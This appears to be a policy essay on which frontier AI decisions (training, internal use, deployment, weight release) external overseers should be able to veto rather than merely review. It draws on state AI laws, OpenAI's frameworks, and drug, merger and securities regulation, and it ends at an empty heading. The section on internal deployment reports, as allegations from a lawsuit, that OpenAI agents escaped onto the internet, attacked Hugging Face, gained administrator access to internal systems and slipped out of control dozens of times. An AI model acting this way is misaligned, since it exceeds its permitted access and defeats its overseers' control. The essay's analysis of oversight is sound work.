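# Which frontier AI decisions external overseers should be able to veto rather than review

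## The decisions at issue and who takes them now

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models and then decide whether to use them internally, sell access to them, or publish them for anyone to copy. The abilities that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a computer network or develop a weapon, and a model acting on its own can do damage that nobody intended. The companies take most of these decisions themselves, although people outside them bear much of the risk.

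Proposals to change this range from a duty to publish test results to a veto, which is the power to stop a decision before it takes effect, even if the developer objects. Which proposal suits a decision depends a good deal on when in a model's life the decision is made, because the evidence about the model and the chance of correcting a mistake both change over time.

### From the training run to the release of weights

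Before the training run, the computation that produces a model, the developer has a budget, chips, data and a forecast. Nobody can test the model yet, so any estimate of its dangers comes from earlier or smaller models and how fast those improved. The developer can still shrink, delay or cancel the run, and would lose only money and time.

During the training run, the developer can save intermediate copies of the model and test them. Late in the run, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. The model is already writing and running code at this stage, often as an "agent" that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The developer can halt the run and delete the resulting model, but it may not be able to undo what the model has already done.

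The same holds for testing and for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company to write code or do research. At this stage the developer has the model's test results and controls every copy, so in principle it can switch the model off in an afternoon. That control proved limited in July 2026, when agents running on unreleased, experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems,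 and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are a plaintiff's claims, though OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

Public deployment gives outside users access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer then learns far more about the model, because customers try things no test team thought of. It can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back a working cyberattack tool or a set of laboratory instructions that a user has already saved.

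Releasing a model's weights is the only decision in the series that the developer cannot even partly reverse. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and train the safeguards out of it. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have made. If the model has already been on sale for a year, this may also be the best-informed decision in the series.

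An overseer who intervenes before training can prevent almost anything but knows very little about the model. Evidence builds up as development continues, but there is less room for correction, and an overseer who waits until weight release will know a great deal but have only one chance to act.

### Judging the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Accepting one means judging that the evidence is good enough. Unlike the decisions above, this starts no computation and gives nobody access. The decisions to continue training, use the model and release it all rely on that judgment.

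OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a close equivalent. OpenAI documents why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may rely on that single finding to approve continued development, internal use and deployment.

OpenAI arrives at the finding by sorting capabilities into tiers. A model is in the top tier for cyber offence, for example, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a goal. OpenAI runs automated tests first. A weak result can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a strong result is not proof, so OpenAI also uses outside evaluators and human experts who try to misuse the model. It treats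 each round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools may later reveal more of the same model's capabilities. It has sometimes classified a model as having reached a tier because it could not rule that out. The final determination is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

That is a sensible way to reason about something so hard to measure, but it leaves a lot to the judge. A strict judge and a lenient one could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results without breaking the document's rules.

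### Who signs off at OpenAI

At present, the people who make these decisions work for the developer. The leading companies follow safety frameworks that they wrote themselves, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI has two such frameworks. Its governance framework explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practice goes beyond the law.

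A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, oversees the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also by OpenAI, explains that the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight.

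A "no" from the advisory group is therefore only advice. Outsiders have a less direct role. Under the governance framework, OpenAI "may" seek independent expert opinions to assist the advisory group. The company also controls the framework itself. Its legal department runs the process for changing it, and material changes go to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the European Union. OpenAI publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days after the update.

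OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and kept many research projects idle until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI accepted these delays while racing its competitors, which counts against the view that self-written frameworks are only for show.

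In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That source is a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and deserves some caution. OpenAI may have handled all of this well, but its own frameworks did not require any outsider's consent when it set the threshold, judged that a model might have crossed it, chose the response and began to redraft the threshold.

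### What three states require

Three American states have turned part of this voluntary practice into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6. The Illinois House had passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

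The three laws share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

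A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents. The main differences are these:

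| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

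The laws require a developer to describe its danger thresholds but let the developer choose them. A state can enforce what the company has promised, but the company may revise that promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its release, so officials may first read it on the day the public gets the model. None of the three laws requires notice of an individual training run. All three define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That definition covers both paid access to a model on the company's servers, which the developer can reverse, and publication of the model's weights, which it cannot, so both require the same paperwork.

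*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as the significant step Illinois takes beyond the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company then publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits confirm only that companies follow their own standards. A developer with weak standards could pass, and could also train and release a model between yearly audits.

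### Whether a state can stop a release

None of the three laws gives a state that power. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can enforce the duties on developers, by suing for a civil penalty, and the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. The law mentions injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only as a way to protect employees from retaliation for reporting a danger.

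Under a licence-like clause in New York and Illinois law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Neither law lets the agency refuse it because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the final amendment, also authorises a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules. The additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication, not approval of models.

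New York had come closer. As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment replaced that article with the present one, which has neither the prohibition nor the injunction. California's legislature also scaled back SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use assessments from what developers must make public.

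General law remains available. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under state statutes against unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking for an injunction, which OpenAI would have to obey if the court granted it. But the state sued four months after the attack, and the attorney general complains that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little beyond what it had already made public.

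The federal body with the relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Its staff evaluate frontier models and work on methods for testing them, but it is not a licensing agency. Apart from the federal government's direct interventions in 2026, change in Washington is most likely to come through legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with one bipartisan draft, under which incident reports would go to CAISI and any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models would be suspended for three years. The suspension would probably cover all three state laws.

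The states can currently review information, ask questions and impose fines, but developers still make the decisions. That may be enough oversight for mistakes a developer can find and correct on its own servers. It is less clearly enough once an agent has broken into someone else's network or strangers have copies of the weights. The open question is which decisions require more than outside review, comment and later punishment.

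## Veto, binding review, advisory comment and audit

An external overseer is a body outside the developer's management that examines its decisions, such as a regulator, an independent board or a licensed evaluator. It may hold any of four powers. A veto stops a decision before it takes effect. Binding review produces a judgment that the developer must obey, but the overseer may have to correct or reverse a decision already in effect. An advisory comment is an opinion that the developer may reject, though it sometimes must answer publicly. In an audit, the overseer examines what the developer has already done, and the findings lead to correction or penalties only if someone else acts on them. The yearly audit in the Illinois law is an example.

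These powers differ in whether the overseer acts before or after the decision takes effect, whether the developer must obey, what happens if the overseer says nothing, who has to prove their case, and who can overrule the overseer.

A veto can take two forms, which differ in what happens if the overseer does not respond. Under an approval requirement, a decision cannot proceed until the overseer approves it, whereas under a blocking power it goes ahead unless the overseer objects in time.

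| Power | When the overseer acts | Must the developer obey? | If the overseer says nothing | Who usually has to prove their case | Who can overrule the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: approval requirement | Before | Yes | The decision waits | The developer | Usually a court |
| Veto: blocking power | Before, by a deadline | Yes | The decision goes ahead | The overseer | Usually a court |
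| Binding review | Often after | Yes | The decision stands | The overseer or a complainant | A court or appeal body |
| Advisory comment | Before or after | No | The decision stands | The overseer, who has to persuade | The developer |
| After-the-fact audit | After | Only if someone else enforces the findings | The decision stands | Whoever seeks a penalty | Whoever decides whether to enforce |

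Some institutions combine these types of oversight. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding rulings on individual posts but only recommendations on policy.

### Silence and deadlines

American drug law has used both forms of veto. Clarke's *50 Years* recounts that a company could once sell a new drug 60 days after filing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the agency did not object. This was a blocking power, even though the law already required the company to supply evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, even if the agency missed the deadline.

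*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating frontier AI mainly on the model of how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Under what it calls approval regulation, a company may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. If the regulator did not respond, the company would also be unable to proceed.

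The choice between requiring an overseer's approval and only letting it object matters most when the overseer is short of staff. Suppose it can evaluate one AI model a month and three developers apply on the same day. If the law requires approval, each model waits for a decision, however long that takes. If the law only lets the overseer object, a model may go ahead after 60 days without an objection.

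| Day | Silence blocks | Silence permits after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three models arrive | Three models arrive |
| 30 | The overseer decides on model A | The overseer decides on model A |
| 60 | The overseer decides on model B | The overseer decides on model B; model C goes ahead unexamined |
| 90 | The overseer decides on model C | Model C has been in use for a month |

The deadline changes an approval requirement into a power to block, so the overseer's shortage of staff leaves it with no veto over model C. Without the deadline, model C's developer loses an extra month for reasons unrelated to its model.

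A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and by law the statement takes effect after 20 days. Companies normally include a clause, the "delaying amendment", that postpones this while SEC staff review the filing. The SEC's legal power to block a filing therefore works in practice as an approval requirement. When the federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, the reviews stopped and some companies dropped the clause, although nobody had decided that these companies deserved less scrutiny. *Taking the Plunge* (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, 2025) counted 132 registration statements that used the automatic route by November 6, compared with 23 in the shutdown of 2018–19. SEC staff returned to a backlog of more than 900 filings. Their guidance, which Morrison (2025) reproduces in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown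 Guidance on Registration Statements*, confirmed that companies that had dropped the clause did not have to restore it.

An overseer can sometimes get around a deadline by restarting it. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier. Bren (2001) describes how Kelsey kept asking for more data, which restarted the FDA's 60-day deadline each time. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. For 18 months, Kelsey's requests had made the FDA's power to block a drug work like an approval requirement. But this depended on one official repeatedly objecting in time, at an agency with seven full-time physicians reviewing drugs.

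A legislature can choose whether an unanswered application counts as granted or refused. ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, notes that most countries use both rules. Knowsley Council, an English local authority, explains on its *Tacit consent* page that most applicants may assume approval if it misses its deadline, but not where public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment is at stake. A pet shop, for example, has to wait for explicit approval. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) urges the US Congress to write more strong default rules of this general type, which take effect when an agency fails to act. OpenAI's proposed deadline for evaluations raises the same question of what happens when time runs out.

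A deadline is less effective than it seems unless a default outcome takes effect when it passes. In *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, Wu (2025) cites figures from Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) showing that US agencies completed rules and similar actions an average of 386 days after the date Congress had set. Writing a rule takes longer than judging one application, so that average does not apply directly to AI oversight, but the problem of missed deadlines does. The remedies are awkward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people harmed by a delay can sue to compel certain agency actions. Wu warns that penalties for lateness can lead a short-staffed agency to neglect its other work. An AI overseer facing such penalties with too few staff might meet its deadline on one model by giving less attention to the next.

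### Merger review: a waiting period and a court

U.S. antitrust agencies can delay a large merger, but they cannot veto it on their own. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning such a merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing the deal. The agency that takes the case can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for documents, in which case the wait lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. After that, the FTC explains, the companies may close unless the agency has obtained a court order. Even if the agency lets the waiting period expire, it can still sue over the same merger later, under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

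The agency acts before the merger takes effect, and the companies must wait. But the merger can go ahead if the agency does nothing, and if the agency objects, it has to prove its case to a judge, who can overrule it. The agency can therefore delay a merger on its own, but it needs a court order to block one.

The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes both outcomes. A court granted the FTC a preliminary injunction against Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves, and the companies abandoned the deal. Another court ruled against the FTC over the purchase of Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices. The FTC says its lawsuit still pushed the buyer to sell part of a competing business.

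Too many filings can also overload the system. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, reported mergers rose from 1,637 to 3,520, while the share that drew a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The additional mergers may have been less harmful on average, but the FTC's Holly Vedova cited the surge in filings and the agency's limited resources to justify changes to the process in *Making the Second Request Process Both More Streamlined and More Rigorous*.

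A similar waiting period for AI would give an overseer time to test a model before release without making it a licensing agency. To block a release, the overseer would also need a legal standard to take to court. In merger law, the standard is whether a deal may substantially lessen competition. New York's RAISE Act included a similar standard for AI, a ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk, until the final amendment removed it. Adding a waiting period to the present law would give officials time to find a danger but no specific ground for stopping the release.

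### Conditions, suspensions and voluntary reviews

An overseer that can block a decision can also agree to allow it on certain conditions. The FTC let Synopsys complete a $35 billion merger with Ansys under an order to sell certain assets. When the FDA finally approved thalidomide in 1998, for a complication of leprosy, it required a patient registry and pregnancy tests, as Bren reports. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approach for AI. The regulator would authorise training, agree with the developer on experiments to show that the model meets each requirement, and then issue a "model deployment card" stating how the company may use the model and which safeguards it must maintain.

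Approval with conditions is still an approval requirement, because the company cannot proceed without accepting the conditions. The overseer also has binding review if it can later order the company to comply, or tighten the conditions once the model is in use. If it can only report a breach and leave enforcement to a prosecutor, its role after approval is an audit.

An emergency power to suspend may feel like a veto to the company, but it is binding review because the original decision has already taken effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the SEC can still issue a stop order against share offerings that took the automatic route. Suspension can be very fast. German authorities pulled thalidomide from the market, against the manufacturer's wishes, ten days after a pediatrician warned the company about birth defects. By then the drug had been on sale in Germany for at least four years.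 Bren gives an estimate of more than 10,000 children born with deformities in 46 countries. Suspending an AI model on the developer's servers would likewise prevent further harm but not undo past harm.

Some reviews are voluntary in law, but a company may not dare to refuse them. Under the five questions, such a review counts as advisory comment, since the company may lawfully decline to take part or ignore the result. But if refusal would lose the company a government contract or prompt an investigation, the reviewer may in practice be able to stop a release. The US government's voluntary framework for frontier models raises the question of whether its reviewers have this power. Such a power can be effective, but the company has no order to appeal against and perhaps no published standard to meet, and the public cannot count on the review continuing if the government's attitude changes.

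### Formal and actual power

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior has the final word on a subordinate's project. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the possible projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior does best to accept his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

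Aghion and Tirole's model can be applied to AI oversight by treating the overseer as the superior and the developer as the subordinate. If the developer is informed 90% of the time and the overseer 80%, the overseer approves the developer's proposal without the information to judge it in 18% of cases. If overload cuts the overseer's figure to 10%, that share rises to 81%, even though the overseer's legal power is unchanged. Aghion and Tirole also find that urgency shifts real authority to the subordinate, which is a concern in an industry where companies race to release models.

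The model assumes, however, that the subordinate's favourite project is also worth something to the superior. An overseer that expected an unexamined AI system to do more harm than good would be better off refusing it. Kelsey treated thalidomide in roughly this way. She first turned it down because the evidence was poor, before she knew that it caused birth defects. If developers have to prove safety, an overseer can refuse a system without knowing what harm it would do, provided that the overseer has the nerve and the political backing.

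The overseer also has to notice what the developer has left out. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior's formal authority can reduce what a subordinate discloses when their aims differ enough, because the subordinate fears how the superior will use the information. When their aims are close, authority may encourage disclosure instead. In merger review, for example, the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR in January 2025, alleging that it had altered and withheld documents in its filings and sometimes failed to file at all. The case is pending, and the maximum penalty exceeds $650 million, according to the FTC. An AI developer could similarly alter or withhold a worrying test result, and the overseer would then approve the model without knowing what the developer knew about it.

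A veto can also miss the activity that causes harm. While Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets on an "investigational" basis to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. In the United States, 17 children were born with deformities associated with the drug. A veto over only the public deployment of AI models would similarly leave internal use uncovered, and *Certified Safe* names unsanctioned internal deployment as a challenge for its own scheme.

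How often an overseer refuses approval is a poor measure of its influence. A veto that has gone unused for years may no longer constrain companies, or it may be so credible that they have stopped bringing bad proposals. The agencies took action against 18 mergers in fiscal year 2025, but only five of those actions began with a contested lawsuit. Five ended in negotiated orders, and in the other eight the companies abandoned or restructured the deal after the agencies raised concerns. Anyone judging an AI overseer would want to know what developers changed before they applied, and why.

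Advice can carry more weight than its legal status suggests when other people act on it. Early in the 2025 government shutdown, companies were legally free to sell shares without SEC review. But the law firm Davis Polk (2025) knew of no team that was comfortable launching an initial public offering with no review, or with many SEC comments unresolved, and it was unclear whether auditors would give the required consent. This caution made an optional review almost mandatory. An AI evaluator's criticism could have a similar effect if it led hospitals or banks to refuse to buy the model, or insurers to refuse to cover its use. The criticism would have to be public, because buyers and insurers could not act on a confidential letter they hadn't seen.

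Even so, some companies went ahead with offerings. Wang and colleagues found that most were small, and that they had often made significant progress with the SEC before the shutdown. Market pressure influences a company that needs cautious partners, but a developer that keeps its best model for its own research has no customers to lose over it.

### Where each power works best

The case for a veto is strongest when nobody can undo the decision. According to the FTC, before 1976 companies often completed mergers before the agencies could examine them properly, and courts often could not unwind a merger even when the agency proved it unlawful. An approval requirement suits decisions where a single unexamined mistake could be disastrous, because an overloaded overseer then delays decisions instead of letting them through unexamined. A blocking power makes more sense when most proposals are harmless.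 About 98% of the eligible mergers reported in fiscal year 2025 went through without a second request for information, and it is hard to see what the public would have gained by making all of them wait for approval.

Binding review works best when the decision is reversible and the important evidence comes from use. The first published warning about thalidomide that Kelsey noticed was a letter from a British doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking it for a long time. He could not have written that letter before the drug was on sale somewhere. An overseer that can act on such evidence and force a correction may decide better than one that had to rule in advance, if the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

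The case for advisory comment is stronger than its place in the table suggests. If the developer understands the system far better than the overseer does, the overseer's binding decision may be worse than the developer's own. A developer may also speak more freely to people who cannot stop its product. If it rejects public advice and something then goes wrong, it cannot say that a regulator approved.

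Audits suit the thousands of small decisions that no outsider could approve one by one, such as who had access to a model, whether staff ran the promised tests, and whether someone switched off a monitor. They can also reveal when developers bypass the other three powers. In the 2025 fiscal year, companies made 31 late merger filings after their deals had closed, and antitrust agencies look for further violations in news reports and in tips from competitors and customers. An AI overseer with a veto would need a similar way to find decisions that developers never submitted for approval.

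## When a veto is worth its cost

A veto makes every developer wait for an answer, even when the overseer never refuses. It does more damage when the overseer blocks a model that would have done no harm. The argument for accepting these drawbacks has five premises: the possible harm is very large; it falls on outsiders; nobody can undo it or compensate the victims later; the overseer can detect the danger beforehand; and wrongful blocking does less harm than the veto prevents. Economists have studied most of these questions since the 1970s, usually in relation to oil wells, toxic waste or new drugs.

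### How large the harm could be

People who want a veto often have in mind harms, such as an engineered pandemic, that are far larger than the minimum that the state laws count as catastrophic. No AI system has caused harm on that scale, so any estimate of its probability is partly a guess. Experts also disagree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about threats to humanity, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismissed such fears as overblown. A worse problem is that if the imagined harm is large enough, even a minute probability seems to justify blocking anything.

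A veto can be justified even when catastrophe is unlikely. A 2% chance of a $500 billion loss is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would justify a good deal of delay. But to veto a decision, an overseer should have to name a particular harm and explain how the model could cause it, because otherwise the whole case rests on the size of a made-up number.

Disagreement among experts also affects who should decide. Suppose five companies each build an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. Even if none of them is reckless, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is 41%.

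### Who bears the harm

A household can avoid the harm from its own use of an AI system by not buying it, but it can't avoid the harm from other people's use. Guerreiro and colleagues build this distinction into their analysis. For example, an AI agent could break into the network of a hospital that has never dealt with the developer.

Outsiders can also benefit, however. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software protects millions of people who never paid for it, so a developer left to itself might do too little of this work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, use this possibility to argue for some regulation in advance. Fear of a mistaken court judgment can deter companies from activities that would benefit everyone, and a safety standard that they can meet beforehand may reduce that fear.

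Because outsiders are exposed to the risks, a developer's willingness to go ahead is weak evidence that going ahead is good for everyone else. This exposure doesn't prove that developers take too many risks, though. An overseer will block too much if it doesn't count the benefits outsiders would lose when it weighs the harm of a wrongful block.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

The ordinary remedy for harm to outsiders is a lawsuit. A company that must pay for all the damage it does has a reason to take sensible precautions, and it usually knows its own product better than an official would. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

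A companion paper by Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes how limited assets and the chance of avoiding a lawsuit interact. A company weighs the cost of precautions against what it expects to pay after an accident, which is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. A company with $100 billion in assets that could cause $500 billion in damage, and has an 80% chance of being sued, will take precautions as if the accident would cost $80 billion. Doubling the possible damage to $1 trillion would give it no additional reason to be careful.

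A regulator can require precautions even from a company that could not pay for the harm it might cause. But in Shavell's analysis, the regulator cannot tell one company's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard for the average company, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Regulation works better than liability when companies' assets are small compared with the harm, when victims are unlikely to sue, or when companies pose similar risks. Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition for catastrophes, but not for everyday harms that a rich developer can easily pay for.

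Insurance can compensate for only some AI harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it makes an exception for catastrophic risks. Major insurers have also tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Even a generous payout may not repair the loss. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls some losses irreparable because nothing can restore, or sufficiently restore, what people had before.

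Even if every company could pay, lawsuits would have another weakness. Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if a court finds that it took too little care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies what happens when companies don't know where the court will draw that line. Their 1987 working paper of the same title shows that slight uncertainty makes a company too careful, since a small extra precaution may save it from paying anything. Great uncertainty makes it too careless, because the same precaution hardly changes its chance of losing in court. Their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was new at the time, and frontier AI is at least as hard for a court to judge.

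A minimum safety standard can correct that carelessness. Kolstad and colleagues found that the best minimum is usually lower than the level of care society wants, because the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to make up the difference. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supplied a mild extra premise that the proof needed.) This finding weighs against a very strict veto over every AI product. But Kolstad and colleagues make an exception where no lawsuit could succeed and the standard has to provide all the protection. They suggest that this may be so when people suspect that a harm would be catastrophic, but it is too new for anyone to know whom it affects.

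### Undoing the decision

A mistake can be remedied with money or by reversing the decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), the classic work on decisions that cannot be reversed, considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. A planner who builds and then learns that the area was worth more untouched cannot get it back. Waiting keeps both options open, which gives it an extra value, called quasi-option value, that a planner who simply averages the possible outcomes will miss.

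Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out the argument in two periods in *Quasi-Option Value*. Building now brings a certain gain in the first period. In the second, the project proves either beneficial or harmful. A planner who waits gives up the first gain but can cancel the project if it would be harmful. So building now is right only if the immediate gain exceeds the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would bring. If the immediate gain is $1 billion and there is a 2% chance of losing $500 billion, the planner should wait, because the expected loss is $10 billion. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $500 million and the planner should build. Arrow and Fisher themselves stressed that an irreversible action may still be right.

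The planner also has to learn something by waiting. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Many AI developers would say that this opportunity comes from use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, accepts that the risks are real but believes the only way to address them properly is to "ship product and learn". If Altman is right, the planner would learn nothing useful by waiting a year.

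Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for going ahead is stronger when that is the only way to get the information, but they ask how far one has to go. An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells before developing a whole coast, and biologists can study the local plants without any drilling. Similarly, AI developers can test a model on isolated computers or give it to a small group of users first.

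Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy of this kind. The regulator either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, it decides whether to allow wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. In their formula, the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first users and then levels off. With one plausible setting, a trial a quarter of the size needed for certainty has a 50% chance of producing the information. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as a voluntary example. Such a trial is useful only if the developer can cut off access afterwards and the trial cannot cause the catastrophe.

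There is a good argument against any veto over decisions that are easy to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, conclude that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good *and* the cost of undoing it later exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator should permit even an activity it expects to be harmful on average, observe the results, and stop it if necessary. More uncertainty raises the threshold because there is more to learn, contrary to the common view that uncertainty always calls for caution.

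Companies have some control over how expensive a decision is to reverse, though. The FTC and the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC sued Facebook six years later. By then, Ottaviani and Wickelgren observe, Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which made a breakup more expensive. An AI developer could get hospitals and government departments to depend on a model before a reviewer had finished assessing it. The possibility of later reversal can also discourage companies from starting worthwhile projects, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren identify cases in which the regulator does better to decide once and promise not to revisit the decision.

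### Detecting the danger beforehand

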